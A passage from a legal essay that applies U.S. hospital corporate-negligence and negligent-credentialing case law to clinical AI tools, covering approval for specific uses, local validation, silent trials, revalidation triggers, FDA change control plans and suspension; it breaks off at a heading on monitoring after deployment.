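Most of Edwards' corporate claims failed this test. An emergency doctor had prescribed pills when, Edwards said, he needed intravenous antibiotics. Other doctors had overlooked a lab result in his chart for a week, had not consulted an infection specialist soon enough, and had sent him home, he believed, because his Medicare coverage was about to run out. Edwards had no evidence that the hospital knew or should have known that its doctors were making such mistakes.

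Edwards's claim about the catheter rule survived. Brandywine allowed a catheter to stay in one place for up to 72 hours, while a hospital association's manual recommended moving it every 48 hours. The judges did not decide which limit was right. Edwards would have to show that 72 hours was too long, that Brandywine had reason to know it, and that following the rule caused his infection. "A nurse following hospital rules cannot be faulted", Olszewski wrote, but the hospital could be if it should have known the rule was bad.

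The same court seemed more generous six years later in *Whittington v. Episcopal Hospital* (2001). Judge Kunselman (2023) described the case in detail in a dissent in *Corey v. Wilkes-Barre Hospital Company, LLC*. Claudette Milton, twenty-six, had dangerously high blood pressure late in pregnancy. Episcopal's staff sent her home twice in December 1993, although her test results showed that labor should be induced at once. When she returned for the induction, they left her in a waiting room for nearly fourteen hours. She died after an emergency cesarean. A jury awarded $2.2 million and assigned 15 percent of the fault directly to the hospital, separately from its vicarious share. The appeals court upheld the finding of corporate negligence, holding that a hospital has constructive notice of a problem if its own lack of supervision kept it from finding out.

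In *Corey*, nine judges of that court argued over what *Whittington* meant. Joseph Corey was struggling to breathe when an ambulance brought him to Wilkes-Barre General Hospital in August 2013. His widow's expert testified that the emergency department should have measured his arterial blood gases and put him on a ventilator before he tired, and that nobody had been watching him for twelve minutes before he stopped breathing. Corey died two days later. The trial judge withdrew the corporate negligence claim from the jury, which then took about fourteen minutes to find that neither the nurse nor the company supplying the emergency doctor had been negligent. A three-judge panel ordered a new trial, but the nine judges withdrew that decision and ruled for the hospital, five to four.

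King (2023), writing for the majority, held that the evidence concerned the decisions of one nurse and one doctor caring for one very sick man, and so did not show systemic negligence. Judge Olson (2023) agreed in a separate opinion that two colleagues joined. She thought a claim for poor oversight ordinarily requires "numerous and repeated deviations from the standard of care", because repetition gives nurses time to report a problem and supervisors a chance to correct it. She read *Whittington* as a case of such repeated deviations. She allowed that fewer errors might be enough where there was little room for professional disagreement, as in *Welsh v. Bulger*, where a fetal monitor showed a baby in distress and the doctor present was not qualified to perform a cesarean.

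Kunselman, writing for the four dissenters, read *Whittington* as having already decided the point the other way. On that reading, systemic negligence is one way to show that a hospital had notice, but a patient can also prove that proper supervision would have revealed the problem, and a jury should decide whether it would have.

The hospital won, but the decision left some doubt about how much a patient must prove. Only three of the nine judges signed the opinion requiring proof of repeated errors, and King quoted the rule about unsupervised hospitals without rejecting it. A Pennsylvania hospital would be unwise to assume that it can avoid liability by not reviewing a tool's results.

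### Equipment, practitioner, instrument or policy

The judges in these cases were thinking about doctors, nurses and catheters, so applying any of the four duties to an AI tool requires an analogy. The choice of duty still matters because it changes what a patient has to prove.

**Equipment** is the most natural label for something a hospital buys, installs and maintains. The label fits best when the software has plainly failed, for example when an image triage program stops receiving scans and nobody notices for six hours. Such a claim may also be cheaper to bring, because Pennsylvania patients need expert testimony unless the hospital's negligence is obvious, and leaving a program disconnected may well be obvious negligence. In *Matthews v. Clarion Hospital*, Ford Elliott (1999) disagreed with a trial judge who had treated a corporate negligence claim as ordinary malpractice and required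 a medical expert for it.

The patient still needs solid evidence of the failure. In *Corey*, the nurse said only that she could not remember whether the alarms on the patient's monitors sounded. The widow's expert said there had been testimony that the alarms were not on, and King dismissed the point as speculation. An AI tool's logs, if the hospital kept them, may be better evidence than a nurse's memory seven years later.

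"Equipment" is a poor description of a model that works as designed and is still often wrong. If the vendor told the hospital that the program misses one brain bleed in ten, a missed bleed does not show that the program has broken down. The patient would have to argue that the program was never adequate equipment for the job the hospital gave it. That argument is about how the hospital used the program and would almost certainly require an expert.

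A program is not a **practitioner** under these duties, even when it does a doctor's job, such as reading scans that no radiologist checks. The selection duty covers "physicians" and the oversight duty covers "persons", and software is neither. It has no license to verify, and its makers can replace it overnight with a new version under the same name. Calling it a practitioner would let a patient use the negligent-credentialing cases to argue about what the hospital would have found if it had investigated the program's record. But a court can require a hospital to investigate a program before using it under the duties about equipment or rules, without treating the program as a doctor.

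The oversight duty does cover the doctors and nurses who use the program, and for that purpose an AI tool is better seen as their instrument. If a doctor misuses a sound tool, the mistake is the doctor's. Under *Edwards*, the patient then has no corporate negligence claim unless the hospital knew or should have known that its staff were misusing the tool. The patient may still have a vicarious liability claim.

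A hospital also decides who may use the instrument, and that decision was central to *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a Washington case about a surgical robot. In 2008, Dr. Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center. It was Bildsten's first robotic operation without a supervising surgeon, after the two supervised ones that Harrison required. Two other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations.

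The maker, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or with earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had an index of 39 and three such earlier surgeries, and because of his weight, Bildsten did not put him in that position. The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall, and he suffered kidney failure, infection, and nerve and muscle damage. He died about four years later. The doctors and the hospital settled, and the jury found for Intuitive.

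The Supreme Court of Washington ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. A hospital cannot set sensible conditions for using a machine if it does not know the machine's dangers. Justice Owens called the hospital "the gatekeeper between the physician and the use" of the robot, and said that an airline needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do. Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning, but dissented because she did not think a patient could sue over a duty owed to someone else.

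A hospital that licenses an AI tool is similarly a gatekeeper. It can decide which staff may use the tool, what training they need first and which patients they may use it on. If the vendor warned the hospital that nobody had tested the tool on children, and a pediatric ward used it anyway, the warning would be evidence of what the hospital knew. But the duty to warn comes from a state product liability statute and depends on the hospital having bought the product, so a court would first have to decide whether licensed software counts as a purchased product. The reasoning would not apply to an app a doctor had installed on a personal phone. The court in Harrison's case did not decide whether the hospital had been negligent in clearing Bildsten to operate.

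The remaining label is **policy in executable form**, meaning a hospital rule that software carries out. For example, a program might give each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. A committee sets it to alert a nurse only at 80 or above, because a lower threshold would cause too many false alarms. A patient who scores 70 gets no alert and becomes gravely ill. The nurse did nothing wrong, but the hospital chose a number and applied it to every patient, as Brandywine did with its 72 hours.

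Under *Edwards*, this patient would have to prove that 80 was an inadequate setting, that the hospital should have known it was, and that a better setting would have prevented the harm. Useful evidence would include the committee's minutes, the vendor's recommended setting and the practice of other hospitals. A more sensitive setting elsewhere would not be enough by itself, since constant false alarms can also hurt patients if nurses start to ignore alarms.

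The analogy is weaker for the model behind the score. Anyone at Brandywine could read the catheter rule and object to it, but no committee wrote the formula that turns a patient's pulse and lab results into a 70, and perhaps nobody at the hospital could explain it. The policy is therefore better understood as the hospital's decision to rely on the score at a particular setting and for particular patients.

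This label may be less useful in Washington. According to a law firm's summary of *Coolen v. Group Health*, an appeals court held in 2020 that corporate negligence does not impose a duty to establish policies for a particular area of care. That would be a serious obstacle for a patient who complains that a hospital had no policy on sepsis software, but less obviously so for one who complains that the hospital chose a bad setting.

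A patient can use more than one label in the same case. A single sepsis program could lead to an equipment claim if its connection to the lab fails, a rules claim over its alert setting, and an oversight claim if supervisors know that nurses on one ward silence every alert. Of the four labels, only "practitioner" seems to add nothing to the other three.

### Whether a model's errors are systemic by nature

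Software seems at first to meet the *Edwards* test almost automatically. Ten doctors who each miss an infection may do so for ten different reasons, but a model that has learned to underrate infections in dialysis patients will do so for every such patient on every ward until somebody changes it. On this argument, a wrong output is never just one person's mistake, because the hospital uses the same flawed model in everyone's care.

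This argument has considerable merit, because the pattern resembles the catheter example, in which one bad practice harms many patients, more closely than *Whittington*, in which many failures harmed one patient. It could have helped the Corey family if the hospital had used a program to warn of failing breathing and set it to ignore anyone already on a breathing mask, because they could then have challenged a decision that affected every such patient. Their actual evidence was about a nurse's twelve-minute absence and a blood test that nobody ordered.

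Still, some wrong outputs are isolated. A sound model can give a bad answer because a nurse mistyped a weight or a lab result arrived an hour late, and a language model may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. So a patient would need evidence that the tool tends to make the error in similar cases, which could come from running the same version on other patients' records.

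A pattern of errors is not the same as fault, either. A program that catches 90 percent of brain bleeds will keep missing the other 10 percent, but a reasonable hospital might still use it as a second check on its radiologists. Under Olszewski, the hospital itself must be "somehow substandard," and the liability is not strict. If every error of a uniform tool counted as systemic negligence, hospitals would be strictly liable for software, even though they are liable for supervising people only when they are at fault.

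The patient must also prove that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem. In the catheter example, the hospital *should realize* that its patients are getting infected. Edwards lost his claim about early discharge because he could not show that the hospital knew his own discharge was premature or that its doctors regularly made bad discharge decisions. A new model could make the same error in two hundred patients in its first week, before any of them became visibly ill and alerted the hospital.

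That possibility is a problem for Olson's test, which requires numerous errors because errors spread over time give staff a chance to notice and report them. A doctor's errors usually take time to accumulate, but software's may not, so a court that accepted her reasons would do better to ask how long the hospital had to discover the problem than to count the outputs. On Kunselman's view, a hospital that never checked the tool would have constructive notice of whatever a reasonable check would have revealed.

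Because a model treats similar patients uniformly, a single confirmed error may give a hospital notice of a wider problem. If a model misses an infection because the patient was on dialysis, the hospital has reason to suspect the same error in every dialysis patient, and it can test for it. The chief of medicine would learn little about a doctor's other patients from one missed infection. A court would still have to decide how quickly a reasonable hospital would have investigated the model's error.

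### The *Restatement* and live medical decisions

A hospital could try to prevent such errors by checking doctors' decisions as they make them. The medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* is cautious about requiring this. The institute's members approved the draft section on medical institutions' duties in 2024.

Mark Hall, one of the volume's reporters, explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that an institution must use reasonable care when it selects and retains medical professionals, and when it makes medical decisions or actively reviews them. The institute was careful not to require institutions to involve themselves regularly in medical decisions as they happen, as opposed to reviewing them afterwards, because public policy opposes improper institutional influence on professional judgment. An institution that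 chooses to involve itself takes on a more exacting duty. Edwards' suspicion about his discharge illustrates the danger, since a hospital with more control over its doctors could use that control to discharge patients when their insurance runs out.

Pennsylvania's courts have ruled similarly. Olson discussed *Ruff v. York Hospital* (2021), in which two doctors repeatedly judged a heart patient too unstable for a catheter procedure. She went into shock after about a week and later died. Her estate argued that the hospital should have supervised the diagnosis at the bedside. The court found no decision requiring a hospital to "direct or override a physician's clinical judgment" and upheld the jury's verdict for the hospital.

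This reason has little force when a hospital is supervising software. A model has no professional independence to protect, and doctors whose hospital switches off a faulty sepsis score are as free as before to examine the patient and decide. If a system issues prescriptions that a doctor reviews only later, supervising it cannot interfere with a doctor's judgment at the moment of decision, because no doctor is involved yet. The *Restatement*'s caution therefore does not justify leaving a tool unsupervised.

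The caution is more persuasive when a hospital uses the tool to influence its doctors. A program that interrupts a doctor's order, or steers the doctor towards a cheaper drug, involves the hospital in decisions as they are made, which is what the institute was worried about. A ruling that required every hospital to install such programs would be hard to reconcile with the *Restatement*. A hospital that installs one voluntarily has arguably begun to review medical decisions actively, and so has accepted the more demanding duty. This rule has a real drawback, because it could discourage hospitals from adopting useful safety checks. Hall leaves open whether AI, by allowing much more detailed involvement in decisions as they happen, will eventually lead courts to impose broader liability on institutions.

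There is also a practical objection to live supervision. Pennsylvania's hospital association argued in *Thompson* that no hospital can realistically review every doctor's judgment every day. A program is easier to correct than a medical staff, because one change to a setting affects every later patient. But someone with medical training still has to find out whether an output was wrong, and a duty to check each output before anyone acted on it would defeat the purpose of many tools. A more reasonable duty would require a hospital to be able to restrict or stop a tool promptly, and to do so when it has good reason to think the tool is unsafe.

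## Approving an AI tool for use and revalidating it

Hospitals already check a practitioner's qualifications and record before allowing them to practice there, which is called credentialing, and they reconsider the decision later. Patients have sued over careless credentialing since the early 1970s. The credentialing cases below involved practitioners rather than software, but they show what courts expect of a hospital before it relies on work it has not yet seen.

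### How a hospital admits a doctor

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The doctor applies, listing training, licenses, past posts, lawsuits and any lost privileges, and asks for permission to perform particular procedures.
2. Hospital staff verify the answers with the schools, licensing boards and hospitals concerned, and query the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.
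3. A committee of doctors reviews the file and makes a recommendation. The hospital's governing body then decides, and grants a defined list of privileges.
4. Colleagues observe or review the doctor's first cases under each new privilege.
5. After a fixed period the privileges expire, and the doctor has to apply again.

Federal rules require much of this from hospitals that participate in Medicare. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) for medical staff requires the staff to examine each candidate's credentials and periodically appraise its members. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2015) for governing bodies leaves appointments to the body legally responsible for the hospital.

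The regulation does not define "periodic." CMS (2008), the federal agency that runs Medicare, recommends in its guidance for inspectors an appraisal at least every 24 months where state law sets no timetable. The appraisal must cover each task the doctor has permission to perform, and a request to perform any other task requires a separate appraisal. The hospital must also be able to support the task, however skilled the doctor is. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised dozens of other passages in the same manual but left this one unchanged.

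The Joint Commission, a private hospital accreditor, raised its limit on the length of privileges from two years to three, or less where the law requires, according to Calabrese (2022), a lawyer at a firm that advises hospitals. Cost was one reason. A reappointment can take six months and costs an estimated $600 to $800 (The Joint Commission, *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations*, 2023). Hospitals in California may have to keep to two years because state law treats practicing at a hospital with longer terms as unprofessional conduct (JD Supra, *California Law May Limit Hospitals' Ability to Adopt The Joint Commission's Revised Reappointment Timeframe Standards*).

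The commission calls the observed period "focused professional practice evaluation", and it begins when the hospital grants the privilege. Vargas (2026) stresses in *Joint Commission Update 2026* that nobody is exempt because of "board certification, documented experience, or reputation". In 2025, inspectors found problems with the medical staff standards in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys. Some hospitals had never credentialed entire groups of contract radiologists, and others used the same generic evaluation regardless of what the new doctor was permitted to do. A hospital that fails to credential contract radiologists could easily overlook the software they bring with them.

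### *Johnson* and *Frigo*

In July 1975, Dr. Lester Salinsky tried to remove a fragment of a metal pin from James Johnson's right hip at Misericordia Community Hospital in Milwaukee. He damaged a nerve and an artery, which left Johnson's thigh muscles permanently paralyzed. Johnson settled with Salinsky for $140,000 and went to trial against the hospital for giving Salinsky orthopedic privileges.

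The Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hosp* (1981) describes an application from a surgeon, Salinsky, that should have worried anyone who read it. He left the questions about malpractice insurance blank and wrote that no hospital had ever suspended or reduced his privileges, but Family Hospital had withdrawn his permission to operate on hips two months earlier. Another hospital had turned him down, two of those he listed had no record of him, and he had faced seven malpractice suits by the time Misericordia approved him. Misericordia checked none of this. Salinsky signed the approval of his own appointment and soon became chief of staff.

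The jury assigned 80 percent of the fault to the hospital and 20 percent to Salinsky, with damages of $405,000. On appeal, Misericordia argued that Johnson had to prove that Salinsky was already incompetent and that the hospital knew or should have known it. Justice Coffey disagreed, holding that Johnson had to prove only that the hospital had not made a reasonable effort, by the standard of the average hospital, to find out whether Salinsky was qualified. Misericordia had made no such effort, so it had constructive knowledge of his real record.

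Coffey wrote that a hospital must, at a minimum, verify the applicant's statements, ask peers about the applicant, including peers the applicant did not name, and find out about lawsuits and lost privileges. The governing body may leave the investigation to a committee but keeps the duty to appoint only qualified doctors. Hospitals are not insurers of their doctors' competence, so one that investigates carefully and still chooses badly is not negligent. The Wisconsin Civil Jury Instructions Committee's model instruction, *Duty of Hospital* (2024), still cites *Johnson*.

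Liability also requires that a proper investigation would have revealed a problem. In a Michigan case that Coffey discussed, a hospital had not checked a neurosurgeon's references, but it won because a proper check would have shown that he was qualified. By analogy, a hospital that installed an AI tool without testing it could defend itself by showing that the tool would have passed.

Unlike Misericordia, which had investigated nothing, Silver Cross Hospital in Illinois had written requirements but did not follow them. Jean Frigo, who had diabetes, had bunion surgery there in October 1998. Her experts testified that the podiatrist, Dr. Paul Kirchner, cut through an infected ulcer and carried the infection into the wound. She lost the foot the next year. The hospital's experts blamed a bone disease instead, but the jury awarded her almost $7.8 million, and the Illinois Appellate Court upheld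 the verdict in *Frigo v. Silver Cross Hosp.* (2007).

When Silver Cross first gave Kirchner advanced surgical privileges in 1992, its rules called for additional surgical training, such as a surgical residency. His residency was in primary care and included very little foot surgery. The next year the hospital began to require a twelve-month surgical residency, a written examination and thirty recent operative reports. Kirchner never completed the residency or the examination, but the hospital kept renewing his privileges, most recently in May 1998. Staff thought a grandfather clause exempted him, but the hospital's president conceded at trial that its rules contained no such clause.

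Silver Cross also argued that Kirchner had performed hundreds of operations there over six years without a complaint. The argument did not overturn the verdict against the hospital, and it would be weaker still for an AI tool whose mistakes nobody had looked for. *Frigo* is a warning to any hospital that tightens its rules for AI tools without applying them to those already installed. The hospital may exempt those tools, but it would have to justify the exemption.

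### *Larson*, *Walling* and the missing malpractice

After gastric bypass surgery at St. Francis Medical Center in Minnesota in April 2002, Mary Larson needed two more operations, the second an emergency one at another hospital. She and her husband claimed that St. Francis should not have given her surgeon privileges. In *Larson v. Wasemiller* (2007), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that state law allowed this kind of claim, known as negligent credentialing, but did not decide whether the Larsons' claim was true. Justice Hanson counted at least 27 states that recognized negligent credentialing and two courts that had rejected it outright.

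Hanson derived the claim from older duties, including an employer's duty to hire carefully. He quoted a Restatement rule on negligence in employing "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work. The rule is useful to a patient injured by software because it covers badly chosen things as well as people. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* reports that some legal experts would extend negligent credentialing to a health system that does not properly vet an AI system. The article's example is a program that recommends treatment for high blood pressure. Its makers trained it mostly on data from young, healthy people, but a health system uses it for older patients, for whom guidelines suggest different thresholds.

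Ohio has a further requirement that would be awkward to apply to software. Dr. Ransford Brenya performed three heart procedures on Raeann Walling for a rhythm disorder, two of them at Toledo Hospital. The veins between her lungs and heart then narrowed, and nobody noticed. Brenya testified that he had not looked at her chest x-rays, which showed a possible obstruction, and so had not ordered the CT scan that good practice required. She died in April 2014. Four days into the malpractice trial, her father settled with Brenya on confidential terms, and no one stipulated that Brenya had been negligent.

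In *Walling v. Brenya* (2022), the Ohio Supreme Court held 5–2 that a negligent-credentialing claim cannot proceed unless a court finds, in the same case or an earlier one, that the doctor committed malpractice, or the parties stipulate to it. The case against the hospital failed because there was no such finding or stipulation. According to Justice Donnelly, Brenya's testimony was not enough because it did not address what caused the death and no jury had weighed it. Justice Brunner, dissenting, agreed that Walling had to prove malpractice but would have let him prove it at the hospital's trial.

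A program cannot commit malpractice, so a court would need a substitute. The court could look for malpractice by the clinician who relied on the program, but that would exclude patients whose doctors had good reason to believe a wrong answer. It could also accept a finding that the vendor's product was defective, although a tool can be sound and still be wrong for a hospital's patients, as the blood pressure example shows.

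A better substitute would be to require the patient to prove, in the case against the hospital, that the tool's output was wrong and led to the injury. Ohio's requirement ensures that a hospital is liable for choosing a doctor badly only if that doctor's bad treatment harmed the patient, and this would do the same for a badly chosen tool. Hospitals would not be strictly liable for wrong outputs, since the patient would still have to prove that the hospital vetted the tool carelessly and that proper vetting would have prevented the harm.

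Ohio's cases offer some support. In *Schelling v. Humphrey* (2009), the court let patients prove a surgeon's malpractice within their case against the hospital, because his bankruptcy prevented them from suing him. Software can never be sued. Donnelly also pointed out that a claim for negligently hiring an employee requires no earlier finding against the employee. But he declined to widen the *Schelling* exception, partly because doctors who settle want to be finished with the case. That reason doesn't apply to a program, though it does apply to the clinician who used it. Until an Ohio court decides the point, a patient should try to get a stipulation of negligence before settling with that clinician.

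### Evidence from the vendor and from the hospital's own patients

For software, the vendor's documents take the place of the application form. A hospital would want to know what the tool is for, whose records the vendor trained and tested it on, how often it was wrong and for which patients, and which version produced those results. It would also ask other hospitals, including some the vendor did not suggest, whether they had restricted the tool or stopped using it. An unanswered question about performance in children or dialysis patients should concern the hospital as much as Salinsky's blank answers about insurance.

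A hospital can confirm a physician's medical degree with a telephone call, but verifying an AI tool takes more work because the vendor's figures may be accurate and still not apply to the hospital's patients. The nearest equivalent to confirming a degree is local validation, which means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients and workflow before relying on it.

The best-known illustration is a sepsis model that Epic supplied with its record system and that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63 at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's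 documents.

The model performed worse in practice than that number may suggest. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert setting the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of them, for a sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flagged) of only 33 percent. It still raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and about seven of every eight alerts were for patients who did not develop sepsis. It flagged only 183 septic patients who had not already received timely antibiotics, the group an early warning is supposed to help.

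Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning needed before real use. If that is right, it supports local validation, because a hospital that used the model without tuning it would have skipped a step the vendor considered necessary. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, made it less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and now recommended training it on a hospital's own data before use. The earlier dependence was a serious weakness because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

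The 2021 figures describe the original model at one medical center, so they are weak evidence against a hospital that tested the revised version on its own patients last year. They are more useful for showing that any hospital has had reason to know since 2021 that a sepsis score can perform far worse on its wards than in the vendor's documents.

Small hospitals will struggle to test how well a tool detects rare conditions. Suppose a hospital has records of only forty brain bleeds, and a program finds thirty-six of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 97 percent. The Joint Commission has a rule for a similar problem, doctors who rarely practice at a hospital. According to Vargas, the hospital may add data from another Medicare-certified institution where the doctor holds the same privileges, but may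 not use it instead of collecting its own. The same rule would suit software quite well if both hospitals run the same version.

### Silent trials, limits and named users

Before a tool affects anyone's care, a hospital can run it on current patients and hide its output from the staff treating them. Researchers call this a silent trial. It tests the tool's live connections to the laboratory and the patient record, which a test on old data cannot do, and wrong output puts no patient at risk. But a silent trial cannot show how staff will react to the tool. Nurses may ignore its alerts, or a radiologist may read a scan less carefully once the program has found nothing, so the hospital still has to observe the tool in use after the trial.

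Utah is now running an experiment of this kind. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a system from Nolla Health has begun issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

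This is close to focused evaluation, with the permission narrow and the supervision heaviest at the start. But the fixed numbers are less reassuring than they may seem. If a system harms a share *p* of its patients, the chance that *n* patients in a row are unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 100 patients without a harmful prescription would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 percent, and 500 would show only that it is below about 0.6 percent. A mistake that harms one patient in a thousand would more likely than not fail to appear among those 500.

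Relaxing review after a hundred patients may be acceptable for acne creams, because most of the possible harm is mild, but it would not be for a system that adjusts insulin. A hospital copying the Utah design should set the number of patients according to how serious an error would be, and should relax review only if the reviewers' findings support it. Utah's pilot is a state experiment with private companies and creates no duty for hospitals, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as proof that staged supervision of an AI tool is feasible.

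A hospital should approve an AI program for specific uses, just as it grants a surgeon privileges for specific procedures. For example, it might approve version 4.2 of a program to move suspected brain bleeds up the queue for adults in the emergency department, with a radiologist still reading every scan. Anyone who wanted to use the program on children, or let it clear normal scans without a reader, would have to request a new approval, as a doctor seeking new privileges must under the CMS guidance.

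The approval should also name the users, by role if not individually, and say what training they need first. The jury in a case like *Taylor*, which involved a surgical robot, can then see whether the hospital considered who was qualified to use the tool. The hospital will also know whom to tell when it finds a fault. One official should be responsible for the tool, and the governing body should see the riskiest approvals itself. The governing body could not escape responsibility by leaving those approvals to a technology committee, at least if a court followed Coffey's reasoning.

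### Fixed intervals and triggers

Revalidation is a new decision, made at set intervals or after a triggering event, about whether a tool may stay in use and for what purposes. Someone has to make that decision after reviewing the performance data the hospital has collected since the last approval.

The most useful feature of a doctor's privileges is that they expire, so the doctor must stop practicing under them if nobody renews them. Software contracts often renew automatically, and the program runs until somebody objects. A hospital could instead give each AI tool's approval an end date. This would catch slow changes that no single event reveals, as well as tools that staff no longer use or that nobody remembers approving.

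Three years would usually be too long to wait before revalidating an AI tool, because the vendor may have replaced the model several times by then, while a surgeon changes little over the same period. The Joint Commission's three-year limit and the 24 months that CMS recommends both apply to practitioners, so neither sets an interval for software. Hospitals could reasonably start by reviewing tools that influence urgent treatment every year and other tools less often, though this is not a legal requirement. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* calls it "a formidable challenge" to write a negligence standard that would give makers of opaque, self-updating algorithms fair warning of how often to retest them, and hospitals would have the same difficulty.

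A calendar is no help when something goes wrong in the second month. The Joint Commission therefore lets hospitals begin a focused evaluation whenever a question arises about a doctor's ability to provide safe care. For an AI tool, at least four events should have the same effect:

- **A new software version.** The hospital approved the old one, and its test results may no longer apply.
- **Changed patients or data.** The hospital opens a dialysis unit, merges with a children's hospital, or buys a laboratory analyzer that reports results differently.
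- **A recall.** The manufacturer or regulator has identified a fault, and the hospital needs to find out whether its own version and settings are affected.
- **A cluster of errors.** Several similar mistakes occur close together, or a single mistake has a cause that would affect every similar patient.

Not every change requires a full review. If the program's screen layout changes, having a few nurses try it for an afternoon may be enough, but a retrained model needs its accuracy tested again. A hospital would look bad in court if it received notice of a change and asked no one to consider it.

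### Software that changes after approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception for changes the FDA has authorized in advance under a predetermined change control plan, so these changes can reach hospitals without new clearance.

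Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer uses a predetermined change control plan to describe the modifications it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again. For example, it might retrain a brain bleed program on scans from new machines, as long as the new version matches the old one's sensitivity on a specified set of tests.

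The FDA's authorization allows the manufacturer to release the update but does not establish that the update works at a particular hospital. A new version could perform better on average across the manufacturer's test sites but worse at a hospital with older scanners. The hospital should therefore ask for a summary of the plan before it buys, and the contract should require notice of each update. The hospital can also keep a set of past cases with confirmed answers and run every new version on them before switching over. The vendor should not have access to those cases, because it could train on them, and the hospital should replace some each year so the set still resembles its patients.

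Some clinical software is not a regulated device, so it has no such plan. General-purpose language models pose the greatest difficulty. A company that sells a hospital a note-drafting program may build it on another company's model, which that company changes for reasons unrelated to medicine. The program's answers then change without any change in its name or appearance. A hospital can ask for a fixed version, but developers eventually retire old models, and the hospital must then accept a replacement by a date it did not choose.

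Testing the replacement is harder than testing a risk score, because a question about a patient may have several good answers and the model may word its answer differently each time. The hospital could put the same few hundred questions to both versions, several times each, and have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Because this takes weeks, the hospital should negotiate a long enough notice period and be ready to switch the feature off if the old version is retired before testing is finished.

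Earlier experience with a tool may also be less useful as evidence after its model changes. If Nolla Health replaced its model after the 300th acne patient, the first 300 cases would be evidence about a system no longer in use, and Utah would have good reason to restart the count. By contrast, Kirchner's record at Silver Cross was evidence about the same man who operated on Frigo.

### Suspension and withdrawal

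Suspension temporarily stops a tool's use, for all patients or only some, while the hospital investigates. Withdrawal ends the approval, so the hospital must approve the tool again before it can be used. Family Hospital had used both measures against Salinsky before he applied to Misericordia. After a report of "continued flagrant bad practices" in December 1972, it suspended his privileges for hip surgery and asked three orthopedic surgeons to review his cases. In January, on their recommendation, it withdrew those privileges and required him to consult a colleague before any open operation.

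A hospital should find it easier to suspend software than to suspend a doctor. Doctors can demand a hearing and an appeal because their livelihoods are at stake, but a program has no such rights and its vendor has only its contract. The hospital's dependence on the program is more likely to be the obstacle. If a hospital has stopped scheduling a night radiologist because a program reads the scans, switching the program off at midnight may be more dangerous than leaving it on. When a hospital approves a tool, it should therefore specify who can suspend it, what staff will do without it, and how the hospital will notify them. A partial suspension, such as turning off a sepsis score for dialysis patients only, will often be the safest choice.

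### A doctor's license and a device's clearance

The most serious objection to comparing AI tools with surgeons is that FDA clearance gives a hospital much less to rely on than a surgeon's license does. A licensed surgeon has completed medical school, examinations and years of supervised practice, which are evidence of general competence, including the ability to recognize an unfamiliar case and ask for help. FDA clearance often means only that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one for a stated use, and the evidence may come from a few thousand selected cases. Clearance doesn't show that the device works for other uses or other patients.

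When a hospital credentials a doctor, it mostly collects judgments that others have already made, but for an AI tool it would have to produce much of the evidence itself. Misericordia could have discovered the truth about Salinsky with a few telephone calls, but a hospital can't learn that way how a sepsis model performs on a ward that has never used it. On this view, courts should not expand the duty to check references to require hospitals to conduct research.

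Courts have not let hospitals rely on a doctor's license alone. Coffey relied on a Georgia case in which a man with chest pains died after a hospital doctor sent him home. The hospital had accepted the doctor because the state had licensed him and colleagues had recommended him, and the judges held that this was not enough. Kirchner was also licensed, but the question in *Frigo* was whether he was qualified for a particular kind of foot surgery. Federal guidance and the Joint Commission's standards also address competence one task at a time. If clearance establishes less about a tool than a license does about a doctor, a hospital has more left to check before it relies on the tool.

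That reply is convincing about whether hospitals have a duty to investigate, but less so about how much they must investigate. *Johnson* holds a hospital to the standard of the average hospital, and the plaintiff needed expert witnesses to describe what average hospitals did. Those experts could describe a settled routine of forms, references and committees. Hospitals' practices for AI tools today vary widely, and some hospitals test almost nothing, so an expert would have no such routine to describe. *Darling* allows a jury to find that a whole industry is doing too little, but a patient's case is far easier when most hospitals already take the precaution that the defendant omitted.

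## Monitoring a tool after deployment

An AI tool that worked well when a hospital approved it can get worse later, for example when patients, data, medical practice or software change. Engineers call changes in a tool's performance over time drift. In *Darling*, the hospital's failure to review a doctor's work was one ground for liability. A duty to check software for drift would extend that ruling by analogy, and hospitals' existing reviews of doctors give some idea of what it would involve.

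### Ongoing and focused professional practice evaluation

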